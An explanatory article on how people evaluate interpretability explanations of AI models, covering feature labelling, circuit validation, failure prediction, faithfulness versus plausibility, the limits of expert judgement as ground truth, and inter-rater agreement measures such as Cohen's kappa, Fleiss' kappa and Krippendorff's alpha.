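# Human evaluation of model explanations: validating circuits, labelling features and predicting failures

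## What people are asked to judge

In human evaluation of model explanations, people judge, write or use explanations of why an AI model behaves as it does, in order to find out how good those explanations are. It belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between input and output. Developers design a model's training process but don't specify the inner workings that result, so when a researcher claims that some part of a model "detects dates", or that a handful of parts "solves the task", there is no specification to check the claim against. It has to be checked another way, often by a person such as an interpretability researcher, a doctor or a paid worker on a crowdsourcing site.

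An explanation here is any account of why a model behaves as it does. It may be a short description of what one part of the model responds to, a diagram of parts that work together, a heatmap that colours an image by how much each region influenced the output, or a written rationale. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into decomposing the model, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Human judgement is used mostly in the last two stages.

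### Features and activating examples

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas, as a person would, or has simply memorised the completion. To find out, they needed parts of the model that they could examine.

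Neurons, the individual units of the network, are poor candidates for people to judge because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common but unproven hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a neuron, or more often a direction in the model's internal activity, that someone proposes represents one concept. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and the feature is active to the extent that the pattern is present.

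The usual tool for finding such directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that takes the model's activity x at one point and rewrites it as a sum:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + … + b + error

Each v is the direction of one feature and stays the same for every input. Each a is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. Training favours a small error and as few non-zero strengths as possible. With thousands or millions of directions available and only a few in use at once, many of them track something a person can name. Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the SAE, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, which imitates the computation of certain layers instead of rebuilding the activity at one point.

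Those features come without names, so a person names each one after looking at its activating examples, the texts or images on which it is active. For a "Texas" feature, the rater might see short passages, such as a news item from Houston, a line about the Alamo and a list of county names, with the words that activate the feature highlighted. The rater works out what the passages have in common and writes a description, or label. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their own brief labels are "very rough interpretations" and miss considerable detail.

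For image models, the examples are pictures. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, built a debugging tool that lists each feature's activation on the current image, its estimated influence on the prediction, a description, and the images that activate it most. The descriptions are generated automatically by a formula that matches those images against a list of text labels.

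Activating examples show what switches a feature on, but not what it then does to the output. Labarta and colleagues cite earlier work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in which only about 10 to 15% of SAE features had a meaningful effect when researchers turned them up or down.

### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is a set of connected model components that a researcher believes produces a particular behaviour. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues sorted related features into groups by hand, named the groups and drew arrows between them. "Dallas" feeds "Texas", "capital" feeds "say a capital", and both paths lead to "say Austin". A diagram like this combines the claims that these groups matter to the answer, that each does what its name describes, and that influence runs along the arrows. A rater could reasonably accept some of these claims and reject others.

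*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example of component roles, in a two-layer model that reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One component, the "indicator", marks each "x", and another, the "aggregator", averages the marks. These roles are known to be correct because the model is derived from a short program in which each component corresponds to a known variable. Models trained in the ordinary way have no such program to check roles against.

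Researchers test circuits by interfering with them. In *ablation*, they switch a component off, typically by setting its activity to zero or to its average, and measure how the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger version that pushes features below zero. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group of features, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the "say a capital" group, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

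*Activation patching* replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of running a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saving the activity at one spot, and inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that spot carried enough information to cause the change.

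When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and switched on "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

That is good evidence that a step represents the state. But people still have to compare the label with the evidence, because an intervention tests whether a component matters and cannot by itself show which words describe it. A group labelled "Texas" might be better labelled "the American South-West". The experiments also rarely give clean results. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioural variance. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

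### Faithfulness and plausibility

When people judge explanations, the most important distinction is between plausibility and faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations that supplies reasons for another model's decisions. Its reasons will sound right, but nothing ties them to the decisions. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it.

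The Dallas circuit shows how easily plausibility can be confused with faithfulness. A person would reason that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, so a rater who sees the same steps in the diagram will be inclined to believe it. That inclination measures plausibility. The evidence for faithfulness comes from the suppression and swapping experiments, and it supports a more complicated account. Lindsey and colleagues found the two-step route alongside a shortcut that leads to "Austin" more directly, so a rater who accepted the two-step route as the whole explanation would be only partly right.

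Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that they assess it through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Human judgment is another proxy, and its particular weakness is that an explanation's plausibility influences it whether or not the study's designers want it to.

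### Three kinds of question

Researchers ask raters (the people who judge, label or predict) three kinds of question. These differ mainly in their ground truth, the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score other answers.

In binary validation, the rater sees a claim about a model, together with some evidence, and accepts it as true or rejects it. Sometimes the correct answer is known independently. The roles in Khan and colleagues' circuits are fixed in advance, and researchers can also mix in decoys, claims they know to be false, to see how many are accepted. Most claims about ordinary trained models have no independently known answer, so the expert's verdict becomes the ground truth. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that researchers often treat human judgements as the gold standard. Its own tests of an automated system use the explanations that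 human researchers published in six circuit studies as the answers the system should reproduce.

In a labelling task, the rater sees examples that activate a feature and describes in their own words what the feature does. Trained models have no list of correct feature meanings, so researchers compare the label with a substitute: a second rater's label, the consensus of several raters, or a role known because it was built into the model. They can also score a label by testing whether someone who reads only the label can predict which new texts will activate the feature.

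In a failure prediction task, the rater sees an explanation, usually with the input, and predicts whether the model's output will be wrong. For example, someone who had studied the Dallas circuit might guess that the model would fail on a village too obscure to activate any state's features. Researchers can check this guess by running the model once and looking up the right answer. In the similar simulation task, people predict the output itself, and a prediction is correct if it matches what the model produces, even when the model is wrong. Both tasks are useful because the scoring doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. But people can often guess that a model will get a hard question wrong without seeing an explanation, so a score means little until researchers compare it with the score of people who saw none.

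### Two ways of sorting the tasks

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed three types of evaluation that most later work refers back to. In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the help of an explanation. *Human-grounded* evaluation simplifies the task, which allows lay participants and larger samples. Their examples are choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), and saying what would have to change for the model to give a different output (counterfactual simulation). *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a formal proxy, such as sparsity, instead of people. They recommend it mainly when human experiments have already validated the kind of model in question, when the method is too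 immature for human experiments, or when such experiments would be unethical.

Scores from ablation and patching are functionally grounded. Feature labelling and simulation are simplified tasks with people. Failure prediction is the real task when a radiologist decides whether to overrule a model on a patient's scan, but a simplified one when a crowdworker answers a quiz about the same scans. Binary validation is harder to classify. It is a simplified task for a lay rater, but accepting or rejecting a colleague's circuit is part of an interpretability researcher's job, so the category of the same questionnaire arguably depends on who fills it in.

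Barez and colleagues offer a more recent list, written for research on model internals. Human interpretability is one of five dimensions in their evaluation framework, and they suggest four tasks for measuring it:

- **Prediction:** people see explanations and predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. The gain in accuracy over people without explanations is the "explanation utility".
- **Identification:** people see erroneous outputs and look for the cause, with and without an explanation, and the researchers record accuracy and time.
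- **Intervention:** people propose fixes for the model's errors, and the researchers count how many work. A related measure, "debugging utility", is the gain in the chance of a successful fix.
- **Agreement:** several people write explanations of the same thing, such as a feature's activating examples, and the researchers measure how far they agree, for instance with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

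Labelling features is the agreement task. Failure prediction falls between prediction, which covers both right and wrong outputs, and identification, which starts from an output already known to be wrong. The list doesn't include binary validation. Barez and colleagues use the other dimensions of their framework, which rely on interventions and other numerical tests, to check whether claims about components are true, and they involve people mainly as users of explanations. That choice is defensible, given how readily raters respond to plausibility, but it leaves out the check practitioners seem to use most often, which is comparing an explanation with expert knowledge. In a survey reported in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), 44% of 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods had checked an explanation's correctness this way, more than had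 used any other check, and 12% had run a user study.

### How rare human studies are

Published papers show the same scarcity. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from six machine-learning conferences held between 2023 and 2025. Only 11% claimed a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The 11% figure is uncertain because a manual check covered only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them, and a 12% error rate is as large as the share being measured. But the share was between 9 and 11% at all six conferences, which random errors would be unlikely to produce. It was about 19% at two other conferences in 2025, on computer vision and language processing.

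An earlier count was far lower. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found human testing in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. They read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned something like a user evaluation, so they missed any study not mentioned there, and the true share is surely higher. Their remarks on the studies they found are perhaps more informative than the percentage. Thirteen studies did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable, yes or no, which is a question about plausibility.

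There is even less evidence on explanations of model internals. Lincroft and colleagues observe that almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability output comes from other methods, mainly ones that score the importance of each part of the input. Labarta and colleagues searched for studies that measured what users gain from adjusting a model's internal activity and found two. One had 12 participants and focused on an interface's usability. The other had 190 and tested whether people could perceive the emotion that researchers had amplified in a model's text.

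## When an expert's judgement can count as ground truth

When an expert accepts the claim that a feature detects dates, that verdict often serves as the ground truth for want of anything better. Treating it that way assumes four things:

1. The claim is precise enough to be true or false.
2. The expert sees evidence that bears on it.
3. On that evidence, the expert can tell true claims from false ones.
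4. Experts err independently of each other, so agreement between them is a sign of truth.

Each of these assumptions has failed in at least one published study.

### A claim that can be true or false

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic explanations as falsifiable, meaning that some possible evidence could show them to be wrong. Published labels are often looser. For example, researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, a "previous-token head". An attention head moves information between positions in a text and gives each earlier position a weight. This one supposedly copied information from each token (a word or piece of a word) to the next. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked the head on 150 examples from a large collection of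 text and found that the previous token got the largest weight in only 42% of them.

Whether that refutes the label depends on what the label meant. If it meant "always", it is false. If it meant "more often than any other position", it may be true. If it covered only the type of sentence that the original researchers studied, general text doesn't test it. Stating the range of inputs and a threshold would resolve this, for example that the head gives the previous token its largest weight in at least 90% of sentences of a certain type. A computer could then check the claim by counting. Precise claims often don't need an expert's judgement, so experts tend to be left with claims that are hard to make precise.

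Jacovi and Goldberg add that every explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some inputs. They want researchers to grade how faithful an explanation is for a given task or range of inputs. If they are right, a yes-or-no question only makes sense when the claim specifies how closely the explanation should match the model.

There may also be no single true explanation to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, many circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations of what its neurons computed. When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms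 and looked for each in the network, both passed every intervention test.

Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply, which is to require only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. Several explanations can meet that standard, and a rater can accept all of them. But the rater can't confirm that one of them is *the* algorithm when no available test separates it from the others. It is unclear how often this happens in large language models, where nobody can list all the candidates. Barez and colleagues treat whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all as an open question.

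### Evidence that could count against the claim

Evidence bears on a claim when it would probably look different if the claim were false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly requires that any check on an explanation be able to refute it. Activating examples appear to meet this requirement, since a feature that doesn't detect dates should be active on texts without dates.

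Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how the sentences that most activate a neuron can mislead a rater. For a given neuron in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, they ranked the sentences in a dataset by how strongly each one activated the neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, and a rater could reasonably have labelled the neuron "song titles". Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking things out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

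This is the "interpretability illusion", in which a neuron shows a clear pattern on one dataset and a different clear pattern on another. Neuron 221 was not unusual, since annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of English, and partly to how BERT represents sentences. Sentences on similar subjects produce similar activity, so the ten that lie farthest along almost any direction are likely to be close to one another and to share a subject. A rater who names that subject has described the ten sentences correctly, but would be wrong to conclude that the neuron encodes it.

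They recommend looking at activating examples from several datasets, and they found some directions whose meaning stayed consistent across datasets. They tested pairs of a neuron and a common word, and in 1.9% of them the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose in all four datasets. That percentage is far higher than expected by chance. Examples from a single dataset can support a claim about how a neuron behaves on that dataset, but a broader claim, such as "Neuron 221 detects song titles", needs evidence from more than one dataset.

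### Telling true claims from false ones

Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured how readily annotators see a pattern. Each set contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, the ten that most activated a randomly chosen direction, or ten drawn at random. Annotators did not know whether a set was a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the random draws. There were only 25 to 33 sets of each type.

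An expert's acceptance is evidence only if the expert accepts true claims more often than false ones:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of true claims accepted ÷ share of false claims accepted)

Annotators can be reliable about one claim and useless about another, even when they look at the same kind of evidence. When a rater who accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones accepts a claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by four. For the claim that ten top sentences have more in common than ten random ones, the annotators' verdict multiplies the odds by almost six (80 ÷ 14). For the claim that a neuron is a more meaningful unit than a random direction, the same annotators' verdict multiplies the odds by about one (80 ÷ 82), so it is no use as evidence.

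Newer methods have not removed the problem. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, cites work in which both SAEs and heatmaps gave plausible interpretations of untrained models with random weights. Raters who find a feature meaningful may therefore be responding to structure in the text rather than to anything the model learned.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. They take human approval to measure plausibility, and want researchers to leave it out of any test of faithfulness. They would also leave out answers that people supply in advance, because those reflect what the model *should* do, and a faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too.

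Jacovi and Goldberg's objection is convincing when the rater sees only an input, an output and an explanation. It is weaker when the rater also sees what happened after researchers switched components off. An expert can then judge whether those results support the proposed circuit without having known the circuit beforehand, just as a referee can judge whether data support a conclusion. The rater's ideas about how the task ought to be done may still influence the verdict, but researchers can measure this influence with decoys, and a study without decoys has no good answer to the objection.

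### Independent errors

If each of three experts wrongly accepts 20% of false claims, and they err independently, all three will accept a given false claim less than 1% of the time. If the same thing misleads all of them, the figure could be as high as 20%, in which case the second and third experts would catch no errors that the first missed.

Raters are likely to share errors because they usually see the same examples and have similar intuitions about how a task is done. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read step-by-step reasoning written by language models and tried to identify which parts of the text had causally depended on which others. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. When a substantial majority chose the same answer, it was right only 40% of the time. Experience did not significantly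 predict who did better.

Agreement helped a little, since 40% is better than 29%. Written reasoning is also an especially hard case because it reads like a person's account of their own thinking, which can lead readers to fill in human connections. An expert with intervention results might do much better. But the experiment shows that people can agree with each other and still be mostly wrong, so agreement can't replace measuring accuracy.

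Researchers can make raters' errors less dependent on each other by giving the raters different evidence. Two raters who both saw Quora questions would probably have agreed that neuron 221 detects song titles. If one had seen the novels instead, they would have disagreed, which would have exposed the illusion.

### Published findings as an answer key

An expert's published analysis usually rests on a long series of experiments, which can make it seem safer than a quick verdict. To test automated systems against six such analyses, Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model. They gave it the components of each published circuit but not their roles. For each component, the agent read experimental results, proposed several hypotheses and requested further experiments until it settled on a description, making about 14 requests on average. GPT-5, an OpenAI model,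 then matched each description to one of the human descriptions for that circuit. The agent's description counted as correct if the match was the one the original researchers had given that component.

The agent often agreed with the researchers, though seldom perfectly. A simpler system, in which Claude saw one fixed batch of results and answered once, did about as well.

When Haklay and colleagues examined the disagreements more closely, they found that some were due to errors in the answer key. The "previous-token head" was one case. Another involved a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. The original researchers had described a large group of its heads as fetching the correct object, but several of them did not do so consistently on 500 examples, so a system could lose marks for describing those heads accurately.

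Some of the agreement was suspect too. The best-known of the six circuits performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. It completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit without showing it any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number, along with their roles. The judge also recalled parts of the circuit. This wasn't obvious from the agent's work, which never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms and still contained mistakes. When a system agrees with experts whose paper was in its training data, the agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Khan and colleagues left the two IOI tasks out of their benchmark for this reason. Agreement from a human rater who has read the IOI paper is weak evidence for much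 the same reason.

To test how far Claude relied on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues blended the real results with increasing proportions of scrambled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially only when more than 70% of the blend was scrambled. The drop means that memory alone can't explain the scores. It is less clear why accuracy was stable below that level, because Claude may have relied on memory or may have detected the real pattern despite the noise.

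Scoring only the final explanation also ignores how a system arrived at it. When the agent studied one IOI head, it tried sentences about talking to test whether the head responded only to acts of giving, and it also tried a sentence in which a company sends a proposal. The simpler system could not run such tests, but a lucky guess from it would score as high as the agent's tested conclusion.

Haklay and colleagues propose a partial alternative that needs no expert. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so the heads in a good group should be interchangeable with each other but not with heads outside it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, while random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. This modestly supports the experts' groupings, but not their descriptions of what the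 heads do, because two heads can be interchangeable even if nobody has described their function correctly.

### Models built around a known mechanism

Researchers can also build a model whose correct explanation they know in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It breaks the program into operations, translates each one into a suitable component, and arranges the components in layers so that each runs after those it depends on.

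The letter-counting task in Khan and colleagues' benchmark began as one of these programs. Given the letters x, a, c, x, the indicator writes 1, 0, 0, 1, and the aggregator turns this into 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Each variable has its own reserved place in the model's activity, so its location and meaning are certain.

Ordinary models are much messier. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero and that its features never overlap. A method could work well on such a model and fail on a real one. Their alternative is a set of 86 small transformers that learn their weights through training, under constraints that hold them to a known circuit. They assign each step of the circuit to a component and penalise the network for three kinds of error:

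- **Wrong answers:** the network gives the wrong output on an ordinary input.
- **Mismatched interventions:** the researchers replace the value of one step with its value on a different input, in both the known circuit and the network, and the two outputs differ.
- **Outside influence:** the researchers replace the activity of a component that has no assigned step, and the output changes.

Without the last penalty, unassigned components could help compute the output while the network still passed the other tests. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained model.

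Researchers can use models like these to test whether a method, or a human expert, can recover a mechanism. The models also provide claims that are definitely true or false, which researchers need to measure a rater's accuracy. Researchers cannot use them to settle a claim about a model that nobody built to a plan, and an expert who does well on a small network with one simple task may do worse on a large one. People also still have to write the natural-language descriptions. Gupta and colleagues say their set is unsuitable for evaluating such descriptions, and Khan and colleagues had to write the role descriptions by hand from the programs.

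### Outcomes of interventions

For ordinary models, the research agenda *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a different standard: "Intervention outcomes are ground truth for interpretability quality." Barez argues that researchers now rely on whether an explanation seems reasonable, on consistency checks and on limited ablations. Under his standard, if an explanation traces a problem to part of the model and changing that part fixes the problem, the explanation located the problem correctly. If an explanation helps an expert notice an error they would otherwise have missed, it "captured something real".

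One of Barez's examples shows why a successful fix isn't enough to establish what a neuron detects. A medical model advises against surgery, and one of its neurons is active on "patient age 72". The neuron might detect age or risk factors in general. Suppressing it could change the advice in either case, so the fix would appear to confirm whichever label the researcher had in mind. If a doctor had asked for the age bias to be removed and the neuron really tracked risk, the model would also lose legitimate risk assessment. The intervention shows that the neuron affects the advice, but to find out which label fits, Barez proposes testing inputs on which the two labels disagree, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly one with few.

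The wrong circuit can also get the better intervention score. To test a circuit, researchers usually replace the signals from the rest of the model with values from another prompt, with averages or with zeros, and measure how well the output is preserved. But the components inside the circuit normally receive those signals and may behave differently without them. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits to check whether the one that better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts also got the better standard score. For circuits that four automated methods had found in language models, the worse circuit got the better score in 13 to 24% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts.

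Those errors lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points on average. The losses were far larger with zeros. On one InterpBench task, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 72% of comparisons between the built-in circuit and an altered one, and the worse circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Geng and colleagues then selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the model's normal signals, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them.

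Their measure of the better circuit is itself an intervention test that uses values from other prompts, so the study mainly shows that reasonable intervention tests can give different results. Researchers also disagree about interventions on directions. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing activity along a direction can produce the expected output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition of an illusion would also count intuitive, desirable explanations as illusions, and that the illusions Makelov's group found in practice came from how the group trained and evaluated the method.

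Interventions are still the best evidence that a component influences an output. They are weaker evidence about whether a circuit is complete, and an expert reviewing them has to check what the researchers substituted for the missing signals.

### The model's own behaviour

Running the model settles any claim about its outputs, as in failure prediction tasks. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* recommends treating interpretability claims as testable hypotheses about when a model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change that. An expert may still have to supply the correct answer, for instance when the output is a diagnosis.

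But good predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would find the content-word heatmaps more convincing, so they would trust the right answers more and perform better with the system than without it. Yet the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. This is also a problem for Barez's suggestion that an explanation which exposes an error has captured something real. The punctuation heatmap does reveal that the answer is wrong, but it gives a false account of why.

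### What only people can settle

Human judgement is a direct test of some claims about people, such as whether a description is understandable. That depends on whether its intended readers understand it, so if the readers are doctors, an interpretability researcher's opinion counts for little. Barez proposes comprehension questions, which are a better test than asking readers whether they understood. People also have to choose between accurate descriptions that differ in detail, because the right amount of detail depends on what the reader wants to do.

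Human judgement also decides which texts fall under an everyday concept. If someone claims that a feature responds to sarcasm, a computer can record when the feature is active, but which texts are sarcastic depends on how people use the word. When competent readers agree that a text is sarcastic, they can hardly all be wrong. They could still be wrong about the feature, which might respond to the exclamation marks that often accompany sarcasm. To test this, researchers need to have readers sort the texts, measure the feature's activity on each one, and include enough examples of sarcasm without exclamation marks.

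## How agreement between raters is measured

Researchers usually check whether two people give the same answer about the same item before relying on readers to sort sarcastic texts from sincere ones, or on experts to judge circuits. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which the raters match. The review *Beyond kappa* (1999) calls it inadequate on its own because some matches happen by chance. For example, two raters who tossed a coin for every item would agree on about half of them.

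In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If one rater accepts a share p₁ of the claims and the other a share p₂, and their answers are unrelated, then p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

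### The same 80% in two studies

Suppose a generous pair of raters and a balanced pair each judge 100 claims about features, and each pair agrees on 80.

| | Generous pair | Balanced pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater accepts | 85 | 50 |
| Both accept | 75 | 40 |
| Both reject | 5 | 40 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Chance agreement | 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.055 ÷ 0.255 = 0.22 | 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60 |

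Two people who each accepted 85% of the claims without reading them would agree on 74 or 75, so the generous pair did only slightly better than chance. When one of the generous raters rejects a claim, the other also rejects it in only 5 cases out of 15, compared with 40 out of 50 for the balanced pair. The generous pair's verdicts are therefore barely reproducible if the study aims to catch false claims.

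For the same percentage agreement, kappa is lower when one answer is much more common than the other. This is called the prevalence problem. Kappa can be negative when agreement is high, as in one scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. If both raters accept the same 90 claims out of 100, and each rejects a different five of the remaining ten, they agree 90% of the time and kappa is −0.05.

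Researchers influence prevalence when they choose the items. Suppose they add 70 absurd decoys to the generous pair's claims, and both raters reject all of them. The pair now agrees on 150 of 170 items, each rater accepts half, and kappa rises from 0.22 to 0.76, although no verdict on the original claims has changed. A study with decoys should therefore report kappa for the real claims separately. The choice of items also makes kappas from different studies hard to compare.

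### More raters, missing answers and graded scales

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both judge every item. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) criticizes evaluations of AI agents for often applying it to rotating pools of raters. In such a pool, "rater 1" is a different person from item to item, so there is no individual acceptance rate to put into the formula.

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, handles any fixed number of ratings per item, and different people can rate different items. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but p_o is the average share of rater pairs that agree. If four of five raters accept a claim, 6 of the 10 possible pairs agree, and the claim contributes 0.6. Chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the acceptance rate pooled across all ratings. Pooling makes a small difference when raters are not equally strict. If one rater accepts 90 of 100 claims and the other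 accepts 70, and they agree on 80, Cohen's kappa is 0.41 and the pooled version is 0.38.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole study. The researcher decides how much each disagreement counts. For accept-or-reject verdicts it counts 0 or 1, and alpha is then almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. On a five-point scale for how well a description fits a feature, a common choice is the squared difference, so that 4 against 5 counts 1 and 1 against 5 counts 16. (Labels in free text need a similarity score instead, because two raters rarely write the same words.)

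Alpha can also use any item with at least two ratings, whereas Fleiss' kappa has to drop every item with a missing answer. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) simulated missing ratings in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*. When half were missing at random, Fleiss' kappa was 24 to 26% too low on average, while alpha was off by less than 1%.

| Study design | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
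| Two raters judge every item, unordered answers | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters judge every item, graded scale | Weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more |
| Three or more ratings per item, unordered answers, none missing | Fleiss' kappa |
| Missing answers, or several raters on a graded scale | Krippendorff's alpha |

One study may need more than one measure of agreement. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers independently judged explanations of 40 SAE features. Their five-point plausibility ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.84. When the study reduced those ratings to pass or fail, the two agreed on 92.5% of features, with a kappa of 0.83. They also chose one of three labels for how each feature's inputs relate to its effect on the output, and agreed on 70% of features, with a kappa of 0.58.

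Some studies of graded scales report "within-one" agreement, the share of rating pairs that differ by at most one point. This share can be high even when raters choose scores at random. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine evaluators rated explanations on qualities such as faithfulness and usefulness. Their ratings matched exactly 32% of the time and were within one point 78% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa and alpha were both about zero. The paper attributes the low coefficients to consistent differences between levels of expertise. But two people picking at random among three neighbouring scores would get almost the same agreement figures, 33% and 78%, so the ratings may contain very little information about the explanations.

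### Verbal bands, and what kappa's critics propose

Researchers often translate kappa into words with a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Its labels are "slight" (up to 0.20), "fair" (0.21 to 0.40), "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60), "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80) and "almost perfect" (above 0.80). Landis and Koch introduced them to discuss how two neurologists had classified the same patients by likelihood of multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* also gives a later version by Altman, which labels everything above 0.80 only "very good", and notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how the verdicts will be used. In the example above, adding the decoys would move the generous pair from "fair" to "substantial" even though neither rater's judgments had changed.

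Kappa's critics mostly object to its chance term, p_e. Two well-known alternatives replace that term and keep the rest of the formula. PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, fixes it at 0.5 for yes-or-no verdicts. Gwet's AC1 sets it to 2p(1 − p), which gets smaller as one answer becomes more common. The balanced pair scores 0.60 on both measures. The generous pair also scores 0.60 on PABAK, but it scores higher on AC1, at 0.73.

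Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, argue that researchers might always prefer AC1. In their study, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the trial had randomised individuals or communities. Observed agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. The low kappa seems partly right, although Zec and colleagues treat it as a paradox. One evaluator classified every trial as "individual", while the other two found 4 and 6 community trials. An evaluator who always gives the same answer shows no ability to tell the two kinds apart, and Cohen's kappa between that evaluator and any other is zero.

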